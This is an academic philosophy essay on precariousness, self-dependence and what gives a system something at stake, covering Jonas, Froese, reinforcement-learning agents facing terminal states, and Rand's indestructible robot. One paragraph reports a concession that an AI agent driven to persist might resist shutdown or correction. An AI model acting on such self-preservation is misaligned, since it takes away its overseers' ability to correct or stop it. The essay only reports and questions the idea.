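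The cognitive scientist Tom Froese thinks that nothing can matter to a system unless its ending would be permanent. His *Life is precious because it is precarious* (2017), also published in Spanish as *La vida es preciosa por ser precaria* (2017), criticizes computationalism, the attempt to explain life and mind as computation. He assumes that having a mind depends on having a living body. An organism has to keep creating the conditions of its own existence, and Froese follows Jonas in thinking that the original reason things matter to it is that it could fail. Single-celled organisms that do not age are still mortal in Froese's sense, because they stay alive only by actively avoiding disintegration.

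He then considers virtual agents, which exist only in computer simulations. The computer scientist Carlos Gershenson had argued that a system dies even if someone can easily re-create it, because that particular instance is lost. Froese agrees about organisms. No description of an organism's organization captures everything about the organism, so anything built from the description would be another member of the same kind. A virtual agent, in his view, consists of nothing beyond its organization, so a later run with the same organization would be the same agent. He concludes that a system is precarious only if it can disintegrate irrevocably.

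The steps of his argument use "mortal" in different senses:

| Step | Meaning of "mortal" |
|---|---|
| An individual life requires the potential to die. | Able to end |
| An organism must keep acting or it will disintegrate. | None of the four (this is self-dependence) |
| Things matter to an organism because it could cease to exist. | Able to end |
| A virtual agent can come back exactly as it was, but an organism cannot. | Unable to return |
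| Meaning therefore requires an individual that can die and that nothing can replace. | Able to end and unable to return |
| A person with no real sense of finitude would probably face serious existential problems. | Certain to end eventually |

Froese's argument does not require the end to be likely. He says that living bodies would still be mortal even if they never aged or fell ill, so the argument seems to need only a nonzero risk of ending. It gives no reason to think that things matter more to an organism in danger than to a safe one.

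The step about irreplaceability is harder to accept. If nothing built later could be the same organism, however similar it was, then by the same reasoning nothing built later could be the same stone as one ground to dust. Irrevocability may distinguish organisms from virtual agents, but it does not distinguish them from stones, so Froese has to rely on self-dependence to distinguish organisms from stones.

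Froese's treatment of virtual agents is also open to question. He identifies the agent with its organization because the same computation can run on different hardware. This shows that the organization can recur, but not that it is the agent. A simulation runs as a physical process in a particular machine, and one could identify the agent with that process instead. Whether an outsider can undo an agent's ending depends partly on this choice.

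### Terminal states in learning agents

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines mortality in a way that engineers could try to build into a machine. The definition uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In most such training, a terminal state ends one round, and then the agent and its environment reset. The paper calls an agent mortal if it faces terminal states in which its sensors, decision-making and means of acting no longer work. The agent cannot continue from such a state, and no external reset brings it back. This is also called an absorbing state, because every action leads straight back to it.

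Mortality in this sense means being able to end and unable to return. Health here means the likelihood that an agent keeps its integrity over some period. Integrity is the ability to avoid terminal states, so an agent loses it once nothing it does can prevent one. Health is therefore not quite the same as survival probability. A robot with an hour of battery left and a two-hour journey to the only charger still works, but it has already lost its integrity. Integrity also has to be judged over a limited period, because an agent facing a constant hazard that no behavior can remove is certain to end eventually, and without a time limit it would have no integrity from the start.

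They treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is harder to reverse than taking off its lid. They describe entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, but also say that no "reasonable amount of time or energy" could bring the agent back, which is a weaker condition. They add that outside help may restore parts of the agent, and that the state is terminal from the agent's perspective because it can no longer act or recover. This fits poorly with the requirement that no external reset bring the agent back. If a robot cannot restart itself but a technician could restart it, its state is terminal from its own perspective but does not meet that requirement.

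Their account also includes self-dependence, since they say that an embodied agent drifts toward terminal states unless it counteracts the drift. But an agent can face a terminal state without drifting toward it. For example, a meteorite could destroy a space probe that needed no upkeep.

Christov-Moore and colleagues infer from these conditions that mortal agents could cope better with unfamiliar situations and come to care for others. Their argument uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its range of possible futures. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period will avoid such states, which requires a model of cause and effect that still works when conditions change. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it may also have reason to protect those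 agents.

The step from facing a permanent end to caring for others is less convincing. In a simulation cited to support it, an agent gave up some freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its representation of the world included the pet's states. In another simulation, agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help it. They helped only when the partner's needs were part of their own drives. Both results suggest that facing a permanent end is not enough to produce care, and that it also matters whose condition the agent's drives or representations include.

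Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They suggest that vulnerable agents may still be easier to correct, because such agents would share some priorities with people, but they give no experimental evidence for this.

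## How the two notions come apart

Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, trace dependence on one's own activity and risk of ending to separate sources. In their account, living systems face two problems: "they are delicate and they are dissipative". The two notions are easy to confuse in a wild bacterium, which both depends on its own activity and is in danger.

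A system is delicate if stronger forces around it, including other organisms, can easily disrupt or destroy it. A system is dissipative if it consists of processes far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state of rest in which energy and matter no longer flow. Such a system comes to rest unless it receives energy or matter from outside.

Delicacy matters mainly for termination risk. How soon a delicate thing breaks depends largely on how rough its surroundings are, and a thing can be delicate without doing anything, like a vase, which needs no supply of energy to remain a vase. Dissipation matters mainly for self-dependence. A hurricane is not delicate, since nobody has a practical way to break one up, but it consists of moving air and ends when the air stops moving.

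The two distinctions match only roughly. A dissipative system can lose its supply, so dissipation adds to its risk, and a delicate organism has to repair itself, so delicacy adds to its self-dependence. A system can also need a supply without doing anything to secure it. The convection rolls in a heated dish of liquid need the heat, but they do nothing to keep the burner on. By contrast, the glider in the ordinary Game of Life has processual but no thermodynamic fragility, in Beer and Di Paolo's terms.

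Vernon and colleagues apply the word "precarious" to surroundings. They write that conditions are precarious when an entity has to work to keep itself alive, which could mean either that it depends on its own activity or that it is in danger.

### A numerical comparison

Two probabilities are enough to separate the notions. The comparison that follows does not come from the literature, and its figures are invented. For a given system and period, let

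- *p*₁ be the chance that the system lasts the period with its regulation at work, and
- *p*₀ be the chance that it lasts the period in the same surroundings without its regulation.

Regulation here includes everything the system does to keep itself going, such as feeding, repair and the replacement of worn parts. Then

termination risk = 1 − *p*₁

share of survival due to the system's own activity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

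Suppose 800 of 1,000 systems survive the period, and 200 would have survived without regulation. Regulation then accounts for 600 of the 800 survivors, a share of 0.75. Epidemiologists use the same kind of fraction to estimate what share of lung cancer cases among smokers would not have occurred without smoking.

| System | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Termination risk | Plain difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀ | Share due to own activity |
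|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed bacterium | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Starving bacterium | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Vase on a shaky shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program kept up by its operators | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The starving bacterium is 80 times as likely to end as the well-fed one, and is in something like the "precarious region" of Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell. But neither bacterium would last without its own activity, so the share of survival that depends on that activity is the same for both. The vase is 50 times as likely to end as the well-fed bacterium, though none of its survival depends on its own activity. If "precariousness" means termination risk, the vase is therefore much more precarious than the well-fed bacterium.

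Real bacteria can also differ in risk while sharing the same kind of dependence. In *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020) deprived cultures of all outside carbon and counted how many cells could still grow into colonies. In the cultures for which they also measured upkeep, this number fell exponentially, at rates from 0.25 to 0.59 per day. All of these bacteria needed continuous upkeep to stay alive, but the fastest death rate was more than twice the slowest. Bacteria that had been growing slowly beforehand died more slowly because they needed less upkeep for their size. Dependence and risk can therefore be causally linked, even though they are different properties.

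### Why the plain difference misleads

Subtracting *p*₀ from *p*₁ might seem a simpler way to measure dependence. It gives 0.99 for the well-fed bacterium and 0.2 for the starving one, as though a bacterium came to depend less on its own activity when its food ran out. The reason is that

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (1 − termination risk) × share

A low difference can therefore mean that the system depends little on its own activity, or only that it will probably die anyway. The difference is still useful for measuring how many systems regulation saves. Regulation saves 99 of 100 well-fed bacteria but 20 of 100 starving ones, because fewer of the starving bacteria survive even with regulation.

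The difference has the same fault when a danger has nothing to do with regulation. Suppose *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.4, and then a virus kills half of all the cells whatever they do. The probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.2. The difference halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the share stays at 0.5. A measure of self-dependence should stay the same here, because the virus did not change what the cells contribute to their own survival.

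Any termination risk *r* below 1 can occur with any share *s* from 0 to 1, because setting *p*₁ = 1 − *r* and *p*₀ = (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) gives a system with those values. Mathematically, then, neither value constrains the other. If *r* is 1, no system survives and the share is undefined.

### How the period changes the result

A starving culture that dies at a rate of 0.59 per day falls to a fifth of its size in about 2.7 days, and one that dies at 0.25 per day takes about 6.4 days. The invented figure of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for a period of several days. Over a single hour, even at the faster rate, a cell has about a 98% chance of lasting, nearly as high as that of the well-fed bacterium in the table.

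The share changes with the period too. If the system has a constant hazard rate λ₁ with regulation and a higher constant rate λ₀ without it, then over a time *t*

share = 1 − e^(−(λ₀ − λ₁)*t*)

The share is close to 0% over a short enough period, because almost anything lasts for a moment after its regulation stops, and it approaches 100% over a long enough period for any system that benefits even slightly from regulation. If regulation lowers the hazard by 0.01 per year, the share is about 1% over one year, 63% over a century and more than 99.9% over a thousand years. A high share is therefore informative only when the period is short compared with how long the system's materials would last by themselves.

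Biselli and colleagues note that some species of bacteria form spores that can survive for thousands of years. Over a month, an active cell of such a species would have a share close to 1, while the spore it forms would have a share close to 0.

A cell can also be alive but already doomed. McShaffrey and colleagues give the example of yeast that has sugar but none of the other nutrients it needs to grow. It produces damaging forms of oxygen and soon dies. For the same cell in the same surroundings, the termination risk is very low over the next minute and very high over a longer period.

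### What it means to remove regulation

The two bacteria have equal shares only because "regulation" in the table includes metabolism and repair. If an experimenter disabled only steering, the loss would hardly affect a well-fed cell, but a starving one might never reach food. Suppose *p*₀ in that experiment is 0.98 for the well-fed cell and 0.02 for the starving one. Their shares are then 0.01 and 0.9, so the cells differ in dependence as well as in risk.

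| What stops | Well-fed bacterium | Starving bacterium | Candle flame | Program kept up by its operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, repair and rebuilding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A flame does no steering or repair. Its only activity is burning, and it ends when the burning stops. The running program also ends if all its activity stops, though the file it started from remains. The bottom row therefore can't be used to tell systems apart, since, as Nave points out, every process trivially depends on its own continuation. The middle row separates the bacteria from the other two, but using it requires a judgment about which activities count as upkeep.

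Removal can also be partial. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* reports that patterns in neural cellular automata recover less well from damage when an experimenter suppresses the small updates that continue after a pattern has formed. Any *p*₀ taken from such a test would depend on how many updates the experimenter suppressed and how much damage the pattern met during the period.

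Regulation sometimes does harm. McShaffrey and colleagues describe regulated cell death, in which a cell takes itself apart through its own chemical pathways. Blocking those pathways may make the cell more likely to survive. If it does, *p*₀ is higher than *p*₁, so the ratio is negative and can't be read as a share.

Harm and benefit can also cancel out. If regulation saves half of a group that would have died without it and kills the half that would have lived, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 0.5. The vase has the same figures, but here regulation determines whether each member of the group lives or dies. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, describe a similar problem in measuring causal influence. When a signal combines with a fair random bit, flipping the signal changes the output in every case but leaves the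 overall distribution of outputs the same, so a measure based on the group's statistics shows no influence.

### What counts as lasting

Biselli and colleagues counted a bacterium as alive if it could still found a colony. Other tests can give different answers. McShaffrey and colleagues report a continuing debate about when death occurs in necrosis, a form of cell death that runs from metabolic collapse through swelling and bursting to calcification. If the cell ends when its metabolism collapses, *p*₀ over a few hours may be close to 0. If it ends only when it bursts, *p*₀ over the same period could be much higher, and the share lower. The program's 0.999 involves a similar choice, to treat a program as the same one after its operators restart it.

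Di Paolo and Thompson's definition is stronger than any of these figures can express. They write that without the network a precarious process "necessarily stops", not that it will probably stop. If one bacterium in a million survived without its regulation, the share that stopped would still be about 0.999999, but it would no longer be true that a bacterium must stop without its regulation.

A share of exactly 1 is not enough for self-dependence either. If a warehouse's staff scrap any robot as soon as its control software fails, no robot lasts without its software, so *p*₀ is 0 and the share is 1. But nothing in the robot runs down when the software fails, and the robot would have lasted for years in a cupboard. Its existence hardly consists in activity in the sense Jonas meant. It also matters why *p*₀ is low, and finding out requires investigating how the system works.

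### Scrambling information instead

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) presents the published measure most similar to this comparison. It leaves the system's machinery unchanged and scrambles the information the system has about its surroundings, meaning the statistical correlation between the two. The investigator first decides where the system ends and its environment begins, and chooses a period and a range of starting conditions. The investigator then calculates how well the system persists over that period with the correlations intact and with them scrambled. The difference measures how much the information contributes to the system's persistence.

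Their informal examples give a sense of the results:

- Moving rocks between fields makes little difference to how many crumble within a year.
- Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to how they fare over the next hour.
- Moving birds that have hidden food to random places in the forest leaves them unable to find it, so more of them die within the year.

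The method can also separate the useful part of the information from the rest. In one model, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location. This information amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food at its own place or either neighboring one without moving, so it does just as well without being able to tell the three middle places apart. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle, which takes about 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this useful part semantic information.

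They measure persistence by low entropy, which roughly means that the system stays within a narrow range of states. Oddly, a human and a rhinoceros could score equally well, so a system could keep its score while losing its identity. They also consider using the probability that the system is still in a state from which it can maintain itself. The value of information is then *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of survival with the information intact and *p*₀ is the chance with it scrambled. This measure has the same fault as the plain difference, since information that a starving animal cannot do without will score low if the animal will probably die anyway. The number of useful bits does not shrink for that reason.

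Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist decides what counts as persisting. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, instead describes viability as an emergent property of the system's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's view fits the current method better, though they hope that the dynamics might one day settle the choice.

The measure does not test self-dependence, whichever definition of persistence one uses. A hurricane would end if its circulation stopped, yet it scores about as low as a rock, which has no circulation. A bacterium in a perfectly uniform broth would die without its metabolism, but it would also score close to zero because it would have nothing useful to detect. Scrambling a bacterium's information about its surroundings is more like disabling its steering than stopping its repairs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest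 that a similar measure could cover information passing between a system's own parts, which would come closer to measuring self-maintenance, but they do not develop it.

Bartlett and colleagues see the hurricane's low score as a merit because they want to distinguish living things from other systems that stay far from equilibrium. Information alone cannot make this distinction. LuValle and colleagues constructed controllers that transmit exactly the same information, yet one succeeds at its task and the other fails. Any test for this distinction must therefore account for what the information does for the system.

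Measuring outcomes other than survival has its own problems. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) compares a system's output with a regulator switched on to its output with a null regulator that always sends zero. The regulator counts as good if switching it on gives the output a shorter description. This works for a thermostat, since a steady temperature has a short description, but less well for an organism, since a dead one can also give very steady readings. Ruffini advises choosing an output that is not already simple without the regulator, which for an organism would mean something other than its vital signs.

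In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) measured survival itself. They simulated a forager that burns fuel at a constant rate, turns toward any food it detects and dies when its fuel runs out. They then added errors to its sense of direction, running the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 error levels. Small errors hardly shortened its life, because it still passed close enough to the food to collect it. If it can detect food from ten times as far away as it can collect it, errors of up to about 6 degrees have almost no effect on its expected lifetime. Above that, its expected lifetime falls sharply.

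How much the forager loses with a completely random sense of direction depends on how much food there is. Its expected lifetime is then

*V* = (*s*₀/μ) / (1 − *v*/*v*\*)

where *s*₀ is its starting fuel, μ is the rate at which it burns fuel, *v* is its speed and *v*\* is the speed at which it would come across food by chance as fast as it burns fuel. The more plentiful the food, the lower *v*\* is. At half of *v*\*, the forager lasts on average twice as long as its starting fuel would. At nine tenths it lasts ten times as long, and as its speed approaches *v*\* its expected lifetime grows without limit. In surroundings that rich, it has almost no need of its sensor and is in very little danger. It still burns fuel at the same rate, and if it stopped collecting food it would be dead within the time that a full tank lasts.

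## Which of the two gives a system something at stake

A forager surrounded by food has as much at stake as one in a desert if stakes come from depending on one's own activity, but almost nothing at stake if they come from the danger of ending. The argument for each view relies on premises that are easy to miss.

### The arguments in premises

The argument from dependence comes largely from Jonas:

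1. A thing that lasts by inertia, such as a stone, has nothing it must do in order to last.
2. An organism lasts only because of what it does.
3. If a thing lasts only because of what it does, some of the things it might do would keep it in existence and others would not.
4. If some of the things it might do would keep it in existence and others would not, its doings can be better or worse for it.
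5. Therefore an organism's doings can be better or worse for it.

The premise about stones is there for contrast, and the derivation does not depend on it. The premise alone does not show that stones have nothing at stake. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing can be better or worse for a thing that has nothing it must do.

The argument from risk is shorter:

1. Something matters to a system only if the system can lose it.
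2. A system that cannot end cannot lose its existence.
3. Therefore, without a real chance of ending, nothing is at stake for a system.

This argument is invalid as it stands. The premises show only that an undying system's existence does not matter to it, and such a system might still lose its comfort or its friends. The argument needs a further premise, that other losses matter only because they threaten the system's existence. It also moves from "cannot end" to "has no real chance of ending", but a system that can end may have almost no chance of doing so.

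The two arguments are compatible, because the argument from dependence gives a sufficient condition for having something at stake and the argument from risk gives a necessary one. Someone could hold both that organisms have something at stake because they stay alive through their own activity and that they would have nothing at stake if they were perfectly safe. A self-dependent thing with nothing at stake would refute the argument from dependence, while a thing that had something at stake despite being in no danger would refute the argument from risk.

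Six cases test the premises. The chance of ending is for a period of a week.

| Case | Would end if its own activity stopped | Chance of ending | Can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | High | No |
| Self-maintainer that never fails | Yes | None | No |
| Bacterium in perfect safety | Yes | None | Presumably not |
| Vase on a shaky shelf | No | High | No |
| Dying patient whom no action can save | Yes | Certain | Yes |
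| Undying being that feels pain | No | None | Yes |

### A flame that keeps itself burning

The candle flame is the most awkward case for the argument from dependence. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax, keeps the vapor hot enough to burn, and creates a rising current of air that draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard holds that these effects serve a function for the flame in a minimal sense, because they help keep it going. If the argument is sound, a draft that blows the flame out is bad for the flame. Few people believe this, and Villalobos and Ward relied on the opposite judgment when they denied that oxygen has any value to a flame.

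The American philosopher Michael Huemer uses a similar example in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, a storm cloud that lasts only as long as it absorbs water vapor. He thinks it absurd to conclude that continuing to exist is good for the cloud. He anticipates the reply that absorbing vapor is hardly an activity, and answers that the same is true of much of what plants, sponges and mussels do.

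A defender could say that a flame has no alternatives. It leans in a draft, but it never does one thing rather than another in order to stay alight, so there is nothing it "might do" in the sense the third premise requires. Excluding the flame this way would also exclude a bacterium's basic metabolism, which involves no choice between alternatives either. The argument would then apply only to regulation, such as steering toward food or switching from one nutrient to another, whereas Jonas meant it to apply to metabolism itself.

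The fourth premise has a different weakness, since it moves from what keeps a thing in existence to what is better for it. A chess move can be good relative to winning even if neither player cares about winning. Similarly, an activity can be good relative to a cell's persistence whether or not persistence is good for the cell. A skeptic can accept that the cell's way of existing sets a standard for it and still doubt that the cell is worse off for failing to meet that standard.

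A self-maintaining system whose repairs always worked because of how it was built would still end without its activity, so it would be self-dependent. But nothing it might do would fail to keep it going, so the third premise would be false of it. Philosophers commonly hold that a standard applies only where something can fall short of it, and on that view this system would neither succeed nor fail at lasting. The argument from dependence therefore requires a system that can fail, but not one that is likely to.

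### Whether safety removes the stakes

Suppose a machine keeps a bacterium's broth at the right temperature, full of nutrients and free of viruses, so reliably that the bacterium has no chance of dying this week. The bacterium still has to keep metabolizing. The argument from risk implies that nothing is at stake for it.

Much depends on what "can lose" means. If it means that the bacterium is the kind of thing that ends when its activity stops, then even this bacterium can lose its existence, but the argument no longer relies on termination risk. If it means that the bacterium has a real chance of losing its existence, given everything that protects it, then its stakes shrink as the machine improves, even if the bacterium stays the same. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that stakes belong to the system itself.

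Huemer gives a reason to reject that second reading. If someone is certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow, whatever they do, the money is still worth having, because having it is better than not having it even when there is no chance of not having it. In the same way, continuing to exist could be better for the sheltered bacterium than ceasing to exist, even though it will never cease to exist.

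The phrase "at stake" ordinarily implies risk, because a stake was originally what a gambler might lose. That is why nobody would describe the million dollars as being "at stake". A gambler whose bet cannot lose also has nothing at stake in this sense, though the money matters to them just as much. The argument from risk probably gets part of its appeal from this ordinary meaning, but it does not follow that outcomes cannot be better or worse for a system that is safe.

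The calculation of an expected loss keeps the chance of a loss apart from its size. If *r* is the probability of the loss and *v* is how bad the loss would be, then

expected loss = *r* × *v*

A treatment that lowers a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 1% makes the expected loss ten times smaller, but it does not make the patient's life matter ten times less to the patient. Termination risk determines only *r*, so *v* has to come from something else. For the vase, *v* is zero, so its expected loss is zero however much the shelf shakes, even though its owner may lose a good deal if it breaks.

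A being that feels pain but cannot die is a counterexample to the argument's conclusion. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) points out that immortal people would still have a motive to avoid pain. Such a being is better off when its pain stops and worse off when the pain returns, though its existence is never at risk. This contradicts the premise that other losses matter only because they threaten existence.

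A harsher version of the case is also a problem for the premise that something matters to a system only if the system can lose it. Suppose the being has always been in the same pain and always will be. It has no comfort to lose, yet its pain is surely bad for it. If so, a state can matter to a being even if the being can never lose it.

### Rand's indestructible robot

The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982) used both arguments together when defending her philosophy, Objectivism. Few academic philosophers have taken Objectivism seriously, but her best-known thought experiment is useful here because it removes nearly everything that could give a thing something at stake.

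Rand (1964), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, defined a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". She argued that acting for a goal requires an alternative, and that the fundamental alternative is existence or nonexistence. In her view, only living organisms face this alternative, because matter can change form but cannot cease to exist, while life continues only through a specific course of action. She then imagined an "immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but cannot be affected, changed or damaged. She concluded that it would have "nothing to gain or to lose", and therefore no interests or goals.

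The remark about a specific course of action is part of the argument from dependence, and the remark about having nothing to lose is part of the argument from risk. The robot neither depends on its own activity nor is at risk of ending, so we can't use it to tell which of the two gives a system something at stake.

Huemer also objects that Rand slides from causes to values. She called an organism's automatic functions goal-directed only in the sense that they result in preserving its life. By that standard, he says, kinetic energy is a value for a rock that gains it by rolling downhill. Rand could reply that a rock's existence does not depend on its kinetic energy. That answers the rock example but not the cloud example, since a cloud's existence does depend on the vapor it absorbs.

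#### Nozick's objections

The American philosopher Robert Nozick answered Rand in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), he objected that Rand assumed what she needed to prove, that a nonliving thing cannot come to harm. The encyclopedia adds that real robots, unlike Rand's, can be damaged or destroyed through their own failure to act. By her reasoning, then, they too can have values.

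This objection denies only that living things alone are vulnerable, and does not dispute the connection between value and vulnerability. Nozick attacked that connection as well. According to a hostile summary, Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. An indestructible machine might, for example, value the survival of a distant forest.

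He also objected to the argument that life is valuable because having values is valuable and requires life. By the same reasoning, cancer would be valuable, since without it nobody would value a cure. One could avoid this by saying that only what is necessary for all values is itself a value. But if Rand was right, being mortal and destructible is necessary for all values, so mortality would be valuable too. The objection works against this defense of the value of life, but it does not show that value is possible without mortality, because a necessary condition for something good need not be good itself.

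Nozick had also asked why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on them. Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and longtime associate of Rand, replied in a 1977 letter to Nozick, which the Ayn Rand Society's blog Check Your Premises later published. He answered that the outcome of the robot's movements would make no difference to the robot, so it could not be acting for the sake of that outcome.

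Binswanger's example is a robot that gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints. He asked what would make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, if one ignores what its designers wanted. People can say that a heart's function is to circulate blood and not to make a sound, partly because circulation benefits the organism. Nothing benefits the robot, so in his view there is no basis for distinguishing its goals from mere effects.

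However, an investigator could find another basis for calling the piles the robot's goal by scattering the stones and rubbing out the footprints. If the robot rebuilds the piles, finding new stones when the old ones are out of reach, and never restores the footprints, then the piles are its goal in a usable sense. Binswanger's underlying point still holds, because the robot may be no better off once the piles are finished. A thermostat also keeps returning a room to a set temperature without benefiting. Having a goal in this sense is therefore not enough to give a system something at stake. A machine programmed to protect a forest would need something more before the forest's fate could be better or worse for the machine.

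#### Invulnerability and lifespan

Rand's robot differs from people in much more than how long it lasts. Some of her readers have worried that medicine could turn people into such robots by ending ageing. One of them asked how life can be the ultimate value if we can value things only because we can die. The Atlas Society, an Objectivist organization, answered in *Immortality and Value* (2011), which begins by saying that Objectivists would try to use any technology that reliably let them live longer.

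In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Gennady Stolyarov argues against the worry that lives without aging would lack value. People who did not age could still die in a car or plane crash, and they would have to keep seeking treatment to reverse the decay of their bodies. He asks whether the lives of intelligent beings descended from animals that hardly age, such as tortoises, would lack a value that human lives have. A creature with no upper limit on its lifespan differs from Rand's robot because it can still be harmed.

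Stolyarov thinks Rand's argument fails even for an indestructible robot, if its mind is like a human's. It could still enjoy music or games, or paint a picture because it wanted to see its ideas take shape. Huemer makes the same point. He agrees that the robot has no values if it is not conscious, or if it is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, but he explains this by what its mind lacks. If it has feelings and desires, he sees no reason why it could not value the things that make it happy.

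Binswanger denied that the robot could feel pleasure or pain, because feeling either would break the conditions of the example. This is a fair reading of Rand, who stipulated that nothing can affect the robot. But the example then can't support the argument from risk, because anyone who believes that stakes come from feeling will also expect an unfeeling robot to have none, whether or not it can end. Huemer adds that a robot nothing could affect would not even be aware of its surroundings, and that a thing incapable of any change could not move or act.

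### What the robot lacks

The robot lacks the capacity to be affected, the need to act to keep existing, and any chance of ending. Adding these separately, as far as possible, shows what each contributes.

Suppose a robot cannot go out of existence and can be affected only by scratches to its paint, which do not impair it. It is hard to see why the scratches would matter to it. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, Moen (2012) imagines a robot that also cannot go out of existence but has the full range of human emotions, and will be very sad if its house burns down. He thinks this robot plainly has a reason not to burn the house down. Neither scratches nor sadness threatens a robot's existence, so whether a change matters to the robot apparently depends on the kind of effect it has.

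A risk of ending does little by itself to give a system something at stake. A uranium atom can decay without anything acting on it. A robot that nothing could influence might likewise vanish at a random moment. One could calculate that risk exactly, but nothing could go well or badly for the robot before it vanished, and there is no more reason to think that vanishing would be bad for it than to think that decay is bad for an atom.

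A robot cannot regain the need to act without also becoming able to end, at least in the sense that it would end if it did not act. Its chance of ending can still be zero, as with the self-maintainer whose repairs always work.

Moen considers a robot with everything except feeling. It can be destroyed, and it can avoid destruction only by acting in certain ways. He thinks none of this gives the robot a reason to do one thing rather than another. Its life would consist of "moving stuff around", and it would not care whether this continued.

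If Moen is right, the argument from dependence fails as well as the argument from risk. But Jonas was concerned with things whose bodies exist only through what they do. Moen's robot might be a ready-made machine that has to step out of the way of falling rocks, and its body would last in a safe place without any activity. A follower of Jonas could therefore agree with Moen about the robot and disagree about a bacterium. Moen could reply that if stepping aside does not make the robot care, he does not see why continual rebuilding would. Neither side has an argument that should do much to persuade the other, because they disagree about whether anything can be good for a being that feels nothing.

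### Stakes from feeling or desire

Views that ground stakes in feeling can explain cases that views based on survival cannot. In one of Moen's examples, a patient about to have surgery can buy an anesthetic for $5. Without it the operation will be excruciating, but the result will be the same and the patient will suffer no psychological problems afterward. The patient clearly has a reason to buy the anesthetic, although survival does not depend on it. Moen says the patient is in the same position, for this choice, as an indestructible robot that can feel.

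Under the argument from risk, a dying patient whom no action can save can still have something at stake, because the patient is certain to lose their life. The argument from dependence also applies for a time, because the patient would die sooner if their breathing or circulation stopped. Yet the decision that matters most may be whether to take morphine, even if it has no effect on when the patient dies, and neither risk nor dependence explains why that decision would matter most.

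Surviving longer can even be worse for someone. Moen imagines a prisoner who will be executed tomorrow and can choose between lethal injection, which kills in ten minutes, and crucifixion, which kills in two days. Crucifixion would keep the prisoner alive longer, but nobody should choose it. He also describes a disease that will kill someone in two years but causes no pain until the last few days. A medicine would give the person two or three more months, but it would take 75% of their salary and cause constant nausea. Moen thinks the person should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough.

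Rand answered that pleasure and pain themselves have life as their standard. She described pain as a warning signal, and noted that children born unable to feel it do not survive long. This is a plausible account of what pain is for, but the dying patient's pain hurts just as much even though it no longer protects anything. Moen makes the same reply to those who say an indestructible robot could not feel. Pain would serve no purpose in such a robot, but something can exist without serving a purpose.

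Enactive philosophers could instead answer that only a self-dependent body can feel anything. Froese, for instance, assumes that having a mind requires a living body. If feeling does require self-dependence, then everything with something at stake is self-dependent, but the badness of pain still lies in how it feels. The claim also needs evidence about what produces feeling, which neither of the numbered arguments provides.

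Views that ground stakes in desire can apply even to systems that cannot be destroyed. Huemer asks why an indestructible robot could not want people to be better off. If desires are enough, such a robot has something at stake in the lives of strangers, even if nothing that happens to them ever affects it. Many philosophers would object that the strangers' success is good for the strangers and need not be good for the robot, particularly if the robot never learns of it. A desire theorist therefore has to say which desires count toward a being's own good, and also what a desire is. A robot that merely rebuilds its piles of stones behaves somewhat as if it wants them to stay up, but it may have nothing like a desire in its mind.

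Words for feeling can be ambiguous in a similar way. "Valence" usually means the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, uses it for a computation that evaluates whether something favors a system's persistence, and holds that an amoeba, a mammal or a machine could carry it out. Finding valence in Page's sense would not settle whether the system feels anything, so someone who thinks a system must feel to have something at stake would need further evidence.

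The main drawback of grounding stakes in feeling or desire is that nothing would be good or bad for a bacterium or a plant if they have neither. Some people will accept this and treat "water is good for the plant" as a remark about what keeps it alive. But Jonas and the enactive tradition wanted to explain how things can be good or bad for such organisms, which this view gives up. Grounding stakes in feeling also makes unfamiliar systems harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for feeling, while an investigator can find out whether a process stops when its network is removed.

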